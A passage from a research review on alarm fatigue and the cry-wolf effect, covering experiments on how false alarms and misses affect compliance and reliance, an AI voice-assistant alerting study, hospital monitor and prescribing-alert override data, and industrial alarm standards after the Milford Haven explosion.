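If compliance and reliance are independent, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Early tests partly supported this. Dixon and Wickens had pilots fly a simulated drone while an alarm monitored its gauges. Misses affected only reliance, but false alarms appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. In most of these early studies, the alarm made only two or three errors of a given type, which was too little data for the researchers to be confident.

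Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a stronger test with 32 undergraduates. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Students had to do mental arithmetic to tell whether the gauge was out of range. There were 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of them with a failure. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and the other two had alarms that were wrong on 32 of the 80 trials. The researchers told these two groups which kind of error to expect.

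| Group | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Average time to report a failure after a true alarm | Students' detection (*d′*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | – | – | – | – | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Perfect alarm | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 8 | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 40 | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

Students with the miss-prone alarm responded to a true alarm as fast as those with a perfect one, so misses had no measurable effect on compliance. False alarms made students about four times slower to respond, a difference of roughly 1.8 standard deviations, calculated from the reported test statistic. Students with frequent false alarms still reported 93% of the failures that the alarm caught. They probably took longer because they were checking the gauge, so the cry-wolf effect here was mostly a delay.

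The evidence on reliance comes from joystick errors early in each trial, before any alarm or failure. A student who trusted the alarm's silence could ignore the gauge and concentrate on the target. The error score averaged 182 in the miss-prone group and 243 in the false-alarm group, compared with at most 131 in the other two. The false-alarm system never missed a failure, so silence always meant there was no failure, yet these students seem to have kept looking at the gauge. They also detected failures less accurately than students with no alarm.

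Later experiments also found that false alarms lower both compliance and reliance, while misses lower mainly reliance. Meyer and colleagues found this asymmetry in response times and in the amount of evidence people required before acting, but not in participants' subjective estimates, so a survey of trust might fail to detect it.

Dixon and colleagues had only about eight students per group, so they could estimate the size of these effects only roughly. One of their faulty alarms sounded 72 times and the other eight, so the number of interruptions, and not just the type of error, may account for some of the damage. They also compared equal numbers of false alarms and misses, but a designer who moves a threshold rarely trades one for the other in equal numbers.

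Wickens and Colcombe did lower a threshold, in an experiment with two groups of 12 student pilots, and found the opposite result: pilots performed better overall with the lower threshold. Their sensitivity (*d′*) in judging conflicts with other aircraft was 3.38, compared with 1.89 with the neutral threshold, and their average error on the flying task was 245, compared with 274. The cry-wolf effect was small. Pilots took up to about a second longer to respond under some conditions, such as when the flying task was easy, but average response times did not differ significantly.

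The two results are less contradictory than they seem. The lower threshold reduced the cockpit alarm's precision only from 78% to 72%, because conflicts were common, and it removed more than half the misses. The false-alarm system of Dixon and colleagues sounded on 80% of the trials in which nothing was wrong. Wickens and Colcombe warn that the benefits they found may not extend to alarms for rare events, where precision may be well below 50%. They also could not fully explain why accuracy improved so much. The two groups of pilots took part in separate experiments.

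### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons why people would stop relying on the alarm's silence even though it had never missed an event. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, which people may discover late or not at all, so users could see the whole system as unreliable without distinguishing its two kinds of error. People may also check the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alarm quickly, though the slow responses in the false-alarm group are some evidence against this.

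Another explanation, from Wiczorek and Meyer's *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), is that people are reluctant to do nothing when unsure, because missing a real event usually seems worse than reacting to a false one. Any loss of confidence in a system would then affect reliance first.

They tested this with 72 students who looked for the digit 3 in blurred images, each shown for one second. A cue indicated whether the digit was present, and students could give up two points to see the image again for three seconds. Half were told that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. Both groups gained ten points for a correct answer and lost ten for a wrong one.

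With the cue that gave more false alarms, students who believed they were screening for cancer often looked again after both "target" and "no target" cues. That pattern disappeared among students who believed they were sorting tissue, who looked again least often of all the groups. The interaction between the framing and the type of system was modest (a partial eta squared of 0.09). Students also looked again more often after "no target" than after "target" even when both cues were correct 80% of the time, which favours the explanation that they feared missing something. Wiczorek and Meyer do not consider the question settled, because their sorting task still involved finding a particular digit and so may not have removed the sense that one error was worse than the other.

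Perceived danger also influences how people judge AI errors. In the first experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), it strongly affected how participants rated an AI that detects people for driverless trains. These ratings measure opinion, not whether someone would act on the next alarm.

Manzey and colleagues found no sign in any of their four experiments that false alarms reduced reliance, but they had not designed the experiments to test this. Because they varied precision by changing the base rate, the alarm's silence was also most likely to be correct in the groups with the most false alarms. Greater reliance on the silences could therefore have hidden any loss of reliance caused by the false alarms.

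### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm uses several levels to show how probable an event is, such as amber for "possible" and red for "probable". This should let people respond at once to strong warnings and postpone or check weak ones. An ordinary alarm uses the same signal for both, so borderline warnings make people less likely to believe near-certain ones.

The first results were encouraging but mixed. Wickens and Colcombe review a 1988 experiment by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz, in which a likelihood alarm improved performance on the monitored task when a second, tracking task was difficult, but did not affect the tracking itself. St. John and Manes later found that likelihood information made visual searches more accurate, but their participants had no other task.

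Wickens and Colcombe then compared two-level and three-level alarms in their cockpit experiments. The three-level alarm turned the display border amber or announced "traffic traffic" when an aircraft would pass close to the boundary between safe and unsafe, and turned the border red or announced "conflict conflict" when the danger was clearer. Pilots judged conflicts no more accurately with three levels than with two. In the first experiment, their flying errors were about 7% higher with three levels, and the extra level slowed their responses when the flying task was difficult.

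One possible reason is that red alerts, the strongest warning in the three-level system, were hardly more credible than alerts in the two-level system. In the first experiment, 81% of red alerts were true, compared with 78% of alerts in the two-level system. In the second, the figures were 71% and 72%. About half of the amber alerts were true, so pilots learned little from an amber alert except that they should look for themselves. A likelihood alarm whose top level was almost always right would be a better test of the idea.

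Several alarm levels may be more useful when people have no other evidence. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey in which likelihood alarms significantly improved decisions in that situation. The cockpit pilots could see the other aircraft on a display, so they had less to gain from being told a case was uncertain. On present evidence, adding levels is not reliably better than one well-chosen threshold. The benefit seems to depend on how much the levels differ in precision and whether users have time to treat them differently.

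### A test with intrusion alerts

Intrusion detection systems flag suspicious activity on companies' computer networks, and analysts decide which alerts to investigate. Up to 99% of the alerts can be false. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked 52 volunteers, mostly students, to sort 50 such alerts, and analysed results from 51 of the volunteers. Each alert concerned an account used from two distant cities within a short time. Participants had a guide with typical travel times and other clues, and chose whether to escalate each alert to a senior analyst. They received no feedback.

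In one group 25 of the 50 alerts were true, and in the other seven were. The second group's alerts had a precision of 14%, close to the Epic sepsis model's 14.5% in the Boston hospitals.

| Median result | 50% of alerts true | 14% of alerts true |
|---|---|---|
| Share of true alerts escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Share of escalated alerts that were true | 80% | 33% |
| Time for all alerts | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

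The difference in the share of true alerts escalated was not statistically significant. The other two differences were large, with rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.56, where 1 would mean no overlap between the groups. Layman and Roden conclude that a system with fewer false alarms would make analysts considerably more accurate and faster.

The accuracy result, a fall from 80% to 33%, is mainly the base-rate effect again, this time in the analysts' own decisions. Participants in both groups were right about three-quarters of the time on average (75% and 76%). The group averages imply that those with mostly false alerts escalated about 23% of the false ones, compared with about 28% in the other group. They were no worse at dismissing an individual false alert, but they had 43 to dismiss instead of 25, and only seven true alerts to find.

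*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), an earlier account of the same experiment, also raises doubts about the time difference. Roden intended to assign people at random but accidentally put all 20 students from one class in the group with 50% true alerts. Most of the participants who had volunteered outside class were in the other group, and they took longer, averaging almost 24 minutes. Some of the students seemed to rush through for course credit, so the groups may have differed in motivation as well as in the alerts they saw.

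The finding about missed attacks is also fragile, because it depends on which alerts count as true. Roden classified only two of the second group's alerts as true, while the later paper counted seven. Participants with mostly false alerts caught more of the true ones under Roden's classification (98% compared with 84%) but fewer on average under the later paper's (69% compared with 78%). An experiment with so few true alerts cannot show whether false alarms make analysts miss attacks.

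### Alerts from an AI assistant

A recent experiment tested which alerts an AI assistant should give when it cannot give them all. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people recruited online watch a grid of 24 changing numbers that described four delivery drones. In each of 20 scenes lasting about 17 seconds, three or four of the numbers became critical, and participants had to click on them. A voice assistant helped, but it had time to announce only some of the problems.

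Before each scene, participants read a briefing that covered either most of the coming problems or only a few. For one group, the assistant announced each problem in full, in the order it appeared, until its speaking time ran out. For the other, it planned its alerts around what the briefing had covered. If someone already expected trouble with drone 3, it might say only "battery low" and use the time saved to announce something unexpected.

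Participants caught 85.8% of problems with the planning assistant and 78.5% with the simpler one. The benefit was clear only after the less complete briefing, when the rates were 86.0% and 74.5%. The planning assistant mentioned 94% of the problems that the briefings had left out, compared with 38% for the simpler one. Its shorter messages made little difference to detection, since participants found 95% of the problems that matched a vague alert and 98% of those that matched a fully specified one.

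The experiment was closer to a test of redundant alerts than of the cry-wolf effect, which it could not test because every alert from both assistants was true. The simpler assistant often alerted people to problems they already knew about, and its helpfulness ratings fell over the session while the planning assistant's held steady. An assistant can therefore improve results by choosing alerts that tell people something new, without any change in the alerts' precision. However, the planning assistant differed in the choice, timing and wording of its alerts, so Das and colleagues could not say how much each contributed. They also controlled what participants knew by writing the briefings, whereas an assistant at work would have to estimate what people know.

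### Rare events, long shifts and experienced staff

Most participants in these experiments were students or other novices. Only two of the 52 people in the intrusion study met Roden's criteria for a background in cybersecurity. Professionals may recognise false alarms faster, and they are held responsible for ignoring a true one. A study of working air traffic controllers found no cry-wolf effect, which is one reason to be cautious about applying results from novices to experts.

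The sessions were also short. Students in the chemical plant experiments worked with the alarm for at most two 13-minute blocks after training, and participants in the intrusion study finished in less than an hour. Sessions this short can show how quickly people adjust to an alarm's precision, but not whether a nurse stops noticing an alert after six months or whether trust recovers when a hospital improves the system.

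Events were also frequent. Half the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment contained a failure. Even in the chemical plant group with the fewest faults, 5% of containers were faulty and a red light appeared about every 19 seconds. Someone who has just handled a true alarm knows what one looks like and has a recent reason to take the next one seriously.

People can miss events simply because they are rare. Layman and Roden describe an experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became a smaller share of the total. The effect was clearest when only 1% were malicious. In another experiment, by Dutt and colleagues, one group trained on intrusion alerts that were 52% true and another on alerts that were 12% true. When both groups later took the same test, the first caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. People may therefore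 respond poorly to rare events because they lack practice at recognising them, as well as because they distrust the alarm.

People at work also have to learn an alarm's precision for themselves. Manzey and colleagues gave students feedback on 100 practice trials and then told them the exact figures, but a clinician may see few alerts and not learn for hours or days which were true. If 14.5% of alerts are true, as with the Boston sepsis alerts, and each alert is independent of the others, about one clinician in five would see no true alert among their first ten. Those clinicians could reasonably conclude that the alarm was worthless, while a colleague who happened to see more true alerts from the same alarm might come to trust it.

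## Bedside monitors and prescribing alerts: what hospital staff do with them

Hospital studies include long exposure to alarms, which short laboratory sessions leave out. Their weakness is that researchers rarely control which alarms staff receive, so most of the evidence is observational. The studies cover bedside monitors, which sound when a heart rhythm or vital sign looks abnormal, and electronic record systems, which show a message when a doctor prescribes a risky drug or opens the chart of a patient who is due for a test or vaccine.

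### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms a day, or one about every eight minutes.

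Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six heart rhythm disturbances against the stored heart tracings and other readings. They judged 88.8% to be false, a precision of about 11%. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, were false, compared with 97% of those for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm.

One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms they checked. This patient's heartbeat was faint in six of the seven electrical leads, and the monitor undercounted beats that were clear in the seventh. The overall result does not depend on this patient. Even if all 5,725 of those alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false.

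Some alarms were useless because of how the hospital had set up the monitors. Accelerated ventricular rhythm is a run of beats that start in the heart's lower chambers at a fairly normal speed. Guidelines recommend no treatment for it, and the manufacturer's default was a silent message. The hospital had changed this to an audible warning, which sounded 4,361 times in the month. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, with a heart rate that averaged 130 to 135. The high-rate alarm threshold was 130, and nobody raised it. The monitor gave 15,433 high-rate alarms for this patient over six days and another 15,296 for the irregular rhythm itself.

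Drew and colleagues examined only alarms that fired, so their results give precision but not sensitivity. They also did not measure response times.

### Response times after many useless alarms

In 2010 a patient died at a US hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit recalled hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. One death doesn't show how common such failures are, and for years hospitals had little direct evidence that frequent alarms made nurses slower to respond.

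Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each room. They counted an alarm as actionable if it correctly reported the child's condition and led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. By this standard, 12.9% of alarms for clinical conditions were actionable in the intensive care unit and 1.0% on the general ward.

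About three-quarters of the alarms in pediatric intensive care were accurate, but most of those needed no response. They outnumbered the false alarms, so a more accurate sensor would have left most of the useless alarms in place.

The main analysis covered 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room. Bonafide and colleagues measured the time until the nurse came in or looked through a window or door. They grouped the alarms by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

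| Non-actionable alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: three-quarters answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: three-quarters answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 9.8 min | 17.8 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 11.6 min | 22.4 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.3 min | 57.6 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The figures for 80 or more useless alarms are based on only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. These probably came from very few patients, because the researchers chose 80 as the cutoff for the top 5% of alarm rates.

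The pattern fits a cry-wolf effect, but it has other possible causes. The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for the nurses' workload or how ill the children were. A nurse who had already checked a restless child several times also had good reason to expect another loose sensor. Nurses also found it hard to tell alarms apart from a distance, because the hospital's system sent their phones a text message with only the room number and the word "monitor".

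A larger study at the same hospital found that nurses could often tell which alarms mattered. *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, from Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, summarises 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses on one unit. *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. The adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes, but the average for actionable alarms was under one minute.

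Nurses also responded faster when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm, when the child had no family at the bedside, and when they had only one patient. They became slightly slower with each hour of a shift, possibly because they were tired or knew the patient better. Nurses with less than a year of experience were faster than their colleagues, perhaps because they had not yet learned how rarely an alarm needs a response.

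The hospital takes the quick responses to actionable alarms as a sign that its nurses were good at predicting which alarms would be important. That would match the laboratory finding that people discount alarms less when they have other evidence. But there were only 50 such alarms, and a nurse who arrives within a minute is more likely to find something to treat than one who arrives after ten. If the researchers kept their earlier definition of "actionable", a quick response may have made an alarm more likely to be counted as actionable.

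### Override rates for prescribing alerts

Many hospital computers check each new prescription against the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs. If the program finds a conflict, it alerts the doctor, who can change the order or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list. The software logs every override, so researchers have far more data on these alerts than on responses to bedside alarms.

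Doctors override most prescribing alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. For drug interaction alerts, O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, calculated a pooled rate of 79.8%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) gives an average of 90% across 16 studies, but those studies differed so much that the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

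Pharmacists and doctors who later reviewed the charts often agreed with the override. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers judged 29–100% of overrides appropriate. The share was 63–100% for allergy alerts, 27–88% for kidney function alerts and 0–95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the variation probably comes from differences in the alerts, the patients and the criteria for an appropriate override.

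*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined the 62 primary care clinicians who overrode interaction alerts most often at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Even in this group, 68% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, reviewers approved of only 29% of 289 overrides of alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys.

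### What a high override rate can mean

An override rate has to be compared with the share of alerts that deserved a response. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports a chart review in which 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant. A doctor who responded perfectly to those alerts would have overridden 93% of them. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the full set of alerts was probably more useful. But whenever few alerts are relevant, correct responses will produce a high override rate.

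Faulty design can also force doctors to override an alert even when they are paying attention. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a message that told doctors to verify a new patient's home medicines. It appeared when they opened the admission form before the pharmacists had finished their part of the verification, so the doctors had to dismiss it.

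The design of an alert also limits what a doctor can do with it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports results for three levels of alert at one hospital. Mandatory alerts stopped 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings stopped 54% and reminders 1%. The hospital used different levels for different problems, so the level of alert doesn't explain the whole gap. But if a hospital turned its warnings into reminders, overrides would probably rise sharply even if alert fatigue stayed the same.

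Some overridden alerts still serve their purpose. "Will monitor" is among the most common reasons doctors give for overriding alerts, and a doctor who keeps a risky drug combination but orders extra blood tests may have done what the alert was meant to prompt. Several of the 20 junior doctors interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they could recognise familiar alerts at a glance and did not feel fatigued by them. Others felt fatigued by the effort of reading alerts carefully. An analyst who judged fatigue from click logs would count the first group as fatigued and could miss the second.

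Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found only one operational definition of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. They argue that fatigue should raise override rates to a similar level for all types of alert, so large differences between types suggest that doctors are judging the content, rightly or wrongly. They propose measuring fatigue as a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This requires someone to judge which responses were appropriate, which most hospitals don't do because it means reading charts.

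The kidney alerts come closer than most data to showing inattention. Prescribers who received 20 or fewer of these alerts over three years overrode 70% of them, while those who received more overrode 90.5%. In the chart review, the prescribers who overrode most often had slightly fewer appropriate overrides than the rest. This counts against the explanation that those who received more alerts overrode them because they prescribed the drugs often and knew when the alert did not apply.

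Ignored alerts and poor results can also share a cause. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert at two Duke University hospitals that used a score based on vital signs to detect patients who were getting worse. It fired 175,357 times in a year, and nurses ignored 86% of the alerts. Introducing it had no measurable effect on deaths or transfers to intensive care. Amusa and colleagues suggest that the threshold was low enough to flag stable patients. If so, paying more attention to the alerts might have helped little.

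### Overload or repetition

Ancker and colleagues, whose main results appear earlier, tried to distinguish between two explanations of alert fatigue. The first is that clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what matters, which predicts that they accept fewer alerts when they have heavier workloads, more alerts or more uninformative alerts. The second is that repeated exposure makes clinicians less responsive, which predicts that acceptance of a new alert starts high and declines. Overload calls for fewer or better alerts, while declining responsiveness might call for redesigning or retiring old ones.

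The study covered 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 16% of them, compared with 27% for the rest. The number of patients or visits per year made no difference to acceptance. This is weak evidence that workload is harmless, because an annual total does not show how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared.

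Fatigue may also explain less of the estimated 30% fall in acceptance for each additional reminder than it seems to. If a clinician always had time to act on the same number of reminders, an increase from the median of 3.2 per visit to 4.2 would reduce the share accepted by 24%, even without fatigue. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' averages, so they did not test whether the same clinician accepted fewer reminders on visits that had more.

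Repetition within the same patient was more clearly linked to overrides. If a clinician overrode a reminder the first time, the chance of overriding a repeat for that patient in the same year was 88%, compared with 52% if the clinician had accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. Some of this could be habit, but a doctor who had a sound reason to reject an alert in March may still have that reason in June, in which case the repeat adds no new information.

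The test for declining sensitivity used only six new reminders. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one, a flu vaccine reminder, and Ancker and colleagues suspect that later in the season more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. They cite an earlier study with the opposite result, in which responses to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors in that study may have approached the most suitable patients first. Neither result settles whether time alone reduces attention, but the evidence for removing repeated alerts is stronger than the evidence for redesigning old ones to look new.

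### Changing limits, delays and alert lists

In stored recordings, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the heart tracing that can reveal a poor blood supply to the heart muscle. About 80% of the alarms lasted less than 30 seconds, and 91% lasted no more than about a minute. By the usual criterion, an episode of poor supply has to last at least a minute, so a one-minute delay would have removed about nine in ten alarms without silencing any episode that met this criterion.

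The same method would be dangerous for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can stop the heart from pumping properly. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, there were 168 true alarms. A 30-second delay would have removed 156 of them (93%), because those episodes stopped within that time, but it would also have postponed the response to the other 12, which were all life-threatening.

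Setting limits to suit the individual patient avoids some of this trade-off, but staff often leave the defaults in place. Only a third of the San Francisco patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) points out that alarm fatigue and competing work can themselves keep nurses from adjusting alarms. Nurses may also lack the authority to change limits. The children's hospital in Philadelphia required a physician's order, and *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* (Ron, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports that most Israeli hospitals have reserved the decision for physicians.

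Other hospitals have changed the default alarm settings for a whole unit. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve* describes a pilot project in a transplant and cardiac intensive care unit. Staff introduced a 10-second delay for low-oxygen alarms, switched off alarms for several minor rhythm disturbances and turned down the volume of less urgent ones. They also tightened a few limits, which would tend to add alarms. The project compared alarm rates and nurses' attitudes before and after the changes, and concluded that new settings and standard training were not enough to improve alarm fatigue. Attitudes are an indirect measure, however, because a nurse could be as annoyed as before but respond faster.

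In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, observers recorded whether intensive care nurses responded effectively to alarms, meaning that they checked the alarm, interpreted it, and then dealt with the cause or told a doctor. Nurses did this for 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual on alarm management and 46.9% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so this modest gain may partly reflect other changes on the units.

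*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Some hospitals disabled or avoided the alarms because earlier experience had shown that nurses could not cope with them.

### Missed events and responses to the remaining alerts

After a hospital raises a threshold or disables an alarm, the drop in alarms is easier to count than the emergencies now missed, because someone has to search for those in the records of patients whose monitors didn't alarm. Short projects may also have too few emergencies to study. At the rate in the San Francisco data, a 16-bed unit would have about five sustained episodes of ventricular tachycardia in two months. If new settings caused the monitors to miss one in ten episodes, and the episodes were independent, there would still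 be a 59% chance that they missed none during the project, making the change look safe.

It is even harder to tell whether staff respond better to the alerts that remain, because removing useless alerts automatically lowers the override rate, the usual measure. Ancker and colleagues cite a project that retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. That drop could occur without any change in how pharmacists respond. For example, if they override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that they always override, they will override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, while making the same decisions about those alerts as before.

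Even a stronger study design cannot show whether doctors read alerts more carefully if the outcome is the number of alerts. *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals on the Burden of Drug-Drug Interaction* (2024) describes a project in Leuven, Belgium, that adjusted how far apart in time two prescriptions could be and still trigger an interaction alert. The researchers used an interrupted time series, which guards against mistaking a long-term decline for an effect by comparing the trend before a change with the trend after it. They set out to measure alerts per 100 prescriptions, and a fall in that number shows only that doctors saw fewer alerts.

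A Dutch trial in nine intensive care units comes closest to answering the question. Doctors received alerts only for drug combinations that posed a high risk in intensive care. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2019) describes the planned stepped-wedge design, in which units adopt a change one after another in random order. *Potential drug-drug interactions in the intensive care* (Bakker, 2023) reports that 40% of the interactions assessed were not clinically relevant in intensive care, where staff monitor patients continuously.

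According to *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, high-risk drug combinations became 12–14% less frequent among the 9,887 patients in the trial. The researchers counted the combinations that patients received, so a change in the mix of alerts could not by itself improve the result. Staff also monitored more of the remaining combinations properly, and patients spent less time in intensive care. The shorter stays are surprising after such a moderate change in prescribing, and other improvements during the year of the trial may have contributed.

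The trial shows that a short list of relevant alerts can change what doctors prescribe. Whether a short list works better than a long one is less clear, because only five of the nine units had interaction alerts beforehand. The other four went from no alerts to selected ones, and the overall result combines both changes. The main outcome also left out lower-risk combinations, so it could not reveal harm from removing alerts.

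Only five of the 44 studies of interaction alerts that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured clinical outcomes. To isolate the effect of alert volume, a hospital would have to keep one set of important alerts unchanged for all its doctors, remove the low-value ones for a randomly chosen half, and compare how the two groups responded to the alerts they shared.

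## Control rooms, air traffic control and accident investigations

Refinery operators and air traffic controllers, like nurses, work with the same alarms for years. After an accident, investigators reconstruct which alarms sounded, which did not and how people responded. One such investigation, into a refinery explosion in Wales, helped persuade the process industries (mainly oil, chemicals and power) to set limits on how many alarms an operator should receive.

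### The Milford Haven explosion

On July 24, 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven injured 26 people. An electrical storm had disturbed the plant that morning, and the operators were still trying to stabilise it when the explosion happened. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated the explosion, and its guidance page *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms over the preceding five hours.

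The alarms obscured a fairly simple fault. An outlet valve had stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid backed up behind the valve and overflowed into the system that burns off surplus gas. A pipe there broke and released flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded.

Adnan (2013), in *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems*, summarises the investigators' findings on the alarms. One sounded every two to three seconds. In the last ten minutes, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, which left about four seconds of one operator's time per alarm. The priority labels were little help, because 87% of the plant's alarms were set to high priority. If the same proportion of the alarms that sounded were high priority, an operator who looked only at those would still have had about 240 to read.

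The cry-wolf effect is a poor explanation for this failure. Many of the 275 alarms may have been accurate, since a single fault can set off alarms throughout a plant. Even if the operators believed every alarm, they might not have had time to work out which one pointed to the valve.

Distrust or habit seems to have mattered more at the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions in September 1998 killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas supply for two weeks. According to HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a human factors briefing note, investigators found that operators routinely ignored the control room's alarms. The operators received 300 to 400 alarms on an ordinary day and 8,500 during one incident, about 12 a minute.

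### Standards for industrial alarms

According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, the Milford Haven explosion led HSE to take a more critical view of alarm management and publish guidance. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), an industry body, published a guide known as EEMUA 191. The International Society of Automation published a US standard, ISA-18.2, in 2009, and an international standard, IEC 62682, followed. HSE lists the British edition of IEC 62682 as relevant good practice in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. The fourth edition of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems* (2024), also covers the international standard's approach to managing alarms from design to audit.

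The central rule in these documents is that an alarm must call for an action. Under HSE's guidance, every alarm should be useful and relevant and have a defined response, and designers should set the alarm level early enough for operators to complete that response before the situation gets worse. To apply the rule, engineers go through a plant's possible alarms one at a time, decide which to keep and record why. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) calls this rationalisation. A message that needs no action can still appear on a screen, and the EEMUA guide has separate categories for alerts, events and prompts.

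This test is stricter than asking whether an alarm is accurate. It would also remove the accurate but useless alarms that were common in the pediatric intensive care unit, or turn them into ordinary messages.

The EEMUA guide also sets targets for alarm volume. An operator should receive no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. In IChemE's example, an alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when it drops below five. At Milford Haven the final rate was more than 27 times the starting threshold.

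Adnan reproduces a survey that compares the EEMUA benchmark with real plants. Standing alarms are those that remain active.

| | Alarms per hour (average) | Alarms per hour (peak) | Standing alarms (average) | Low / medium / high priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEMUA benchmark | 6 or fewer | 60 | 9 | 80 / 15 / 5% |
| Oil and gas | 36 | 1,320 | 50 | 25 / 40 / 35% |
| Petrochemical | 54 | 1,080 | 100 | 25 / 40 / 35% |
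| Power | 48 | 2,100 | 65 | 25 / 40 / 35% |

The average plant in each industry had at least six times as many alarms as the benchmark allows. Hospitals can exceed it too. The San Francisco intensive care units had 187 audible alarms per occupied bed each day, so a nurse with two patients would hear about 374 a day. The limit for a control room operator is 144 a day.

A volume target protects people from overload, but does not ensure that the remaining alarms are useful. A plant could meet it by raising every threshold until operators received six alarms an hour, most of them false, and missed several faults a week. The cockpit specifications that Swets and colleagues criticised had the opposite weakness, because they demanded high sensitivity without limiting false alarms. A sound specification needs to limit both the number of alarms and the number of missed faults.

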